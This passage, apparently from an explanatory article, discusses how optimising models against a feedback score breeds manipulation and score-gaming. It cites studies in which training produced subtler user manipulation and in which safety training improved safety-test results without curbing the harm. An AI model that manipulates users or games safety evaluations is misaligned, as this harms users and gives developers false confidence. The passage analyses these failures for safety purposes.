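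Developers sometimes use another model to remove bad conversations from the training data. Williams and colleagues tried this, and it helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. Adding ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's results on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence.

The remaining option is to optimise less. When Meta gave hearts a smaller weight, hearts rose a third as much and helpfulness suffered much less. Its researchers also penalised the model for moving too far from its starting point. In the earlier example, choosing among 20 versions instead of 1,000 would reduce the winner's apparent gain to 0.42 points and its real gain to 0.08. Four fifths of the apparent gain would still be false, so optimising less wouldn't make the score more accurate in this case, and it would give up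 some real benefit.

Choosing from a small random set of versions protects much better against rare tricks. If five in every 1,000 versions have one, a random set of 20 has only about a 10 per cent chance of including any. This protection requires the developer to make the versions without using the score. Training repeatedly adjusts a model towards whatever scored well last time, so it can find tricks that a random set would almost never contain. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, a model that started out almost entirely well behaved showed harmful behaviour within a few rounds.
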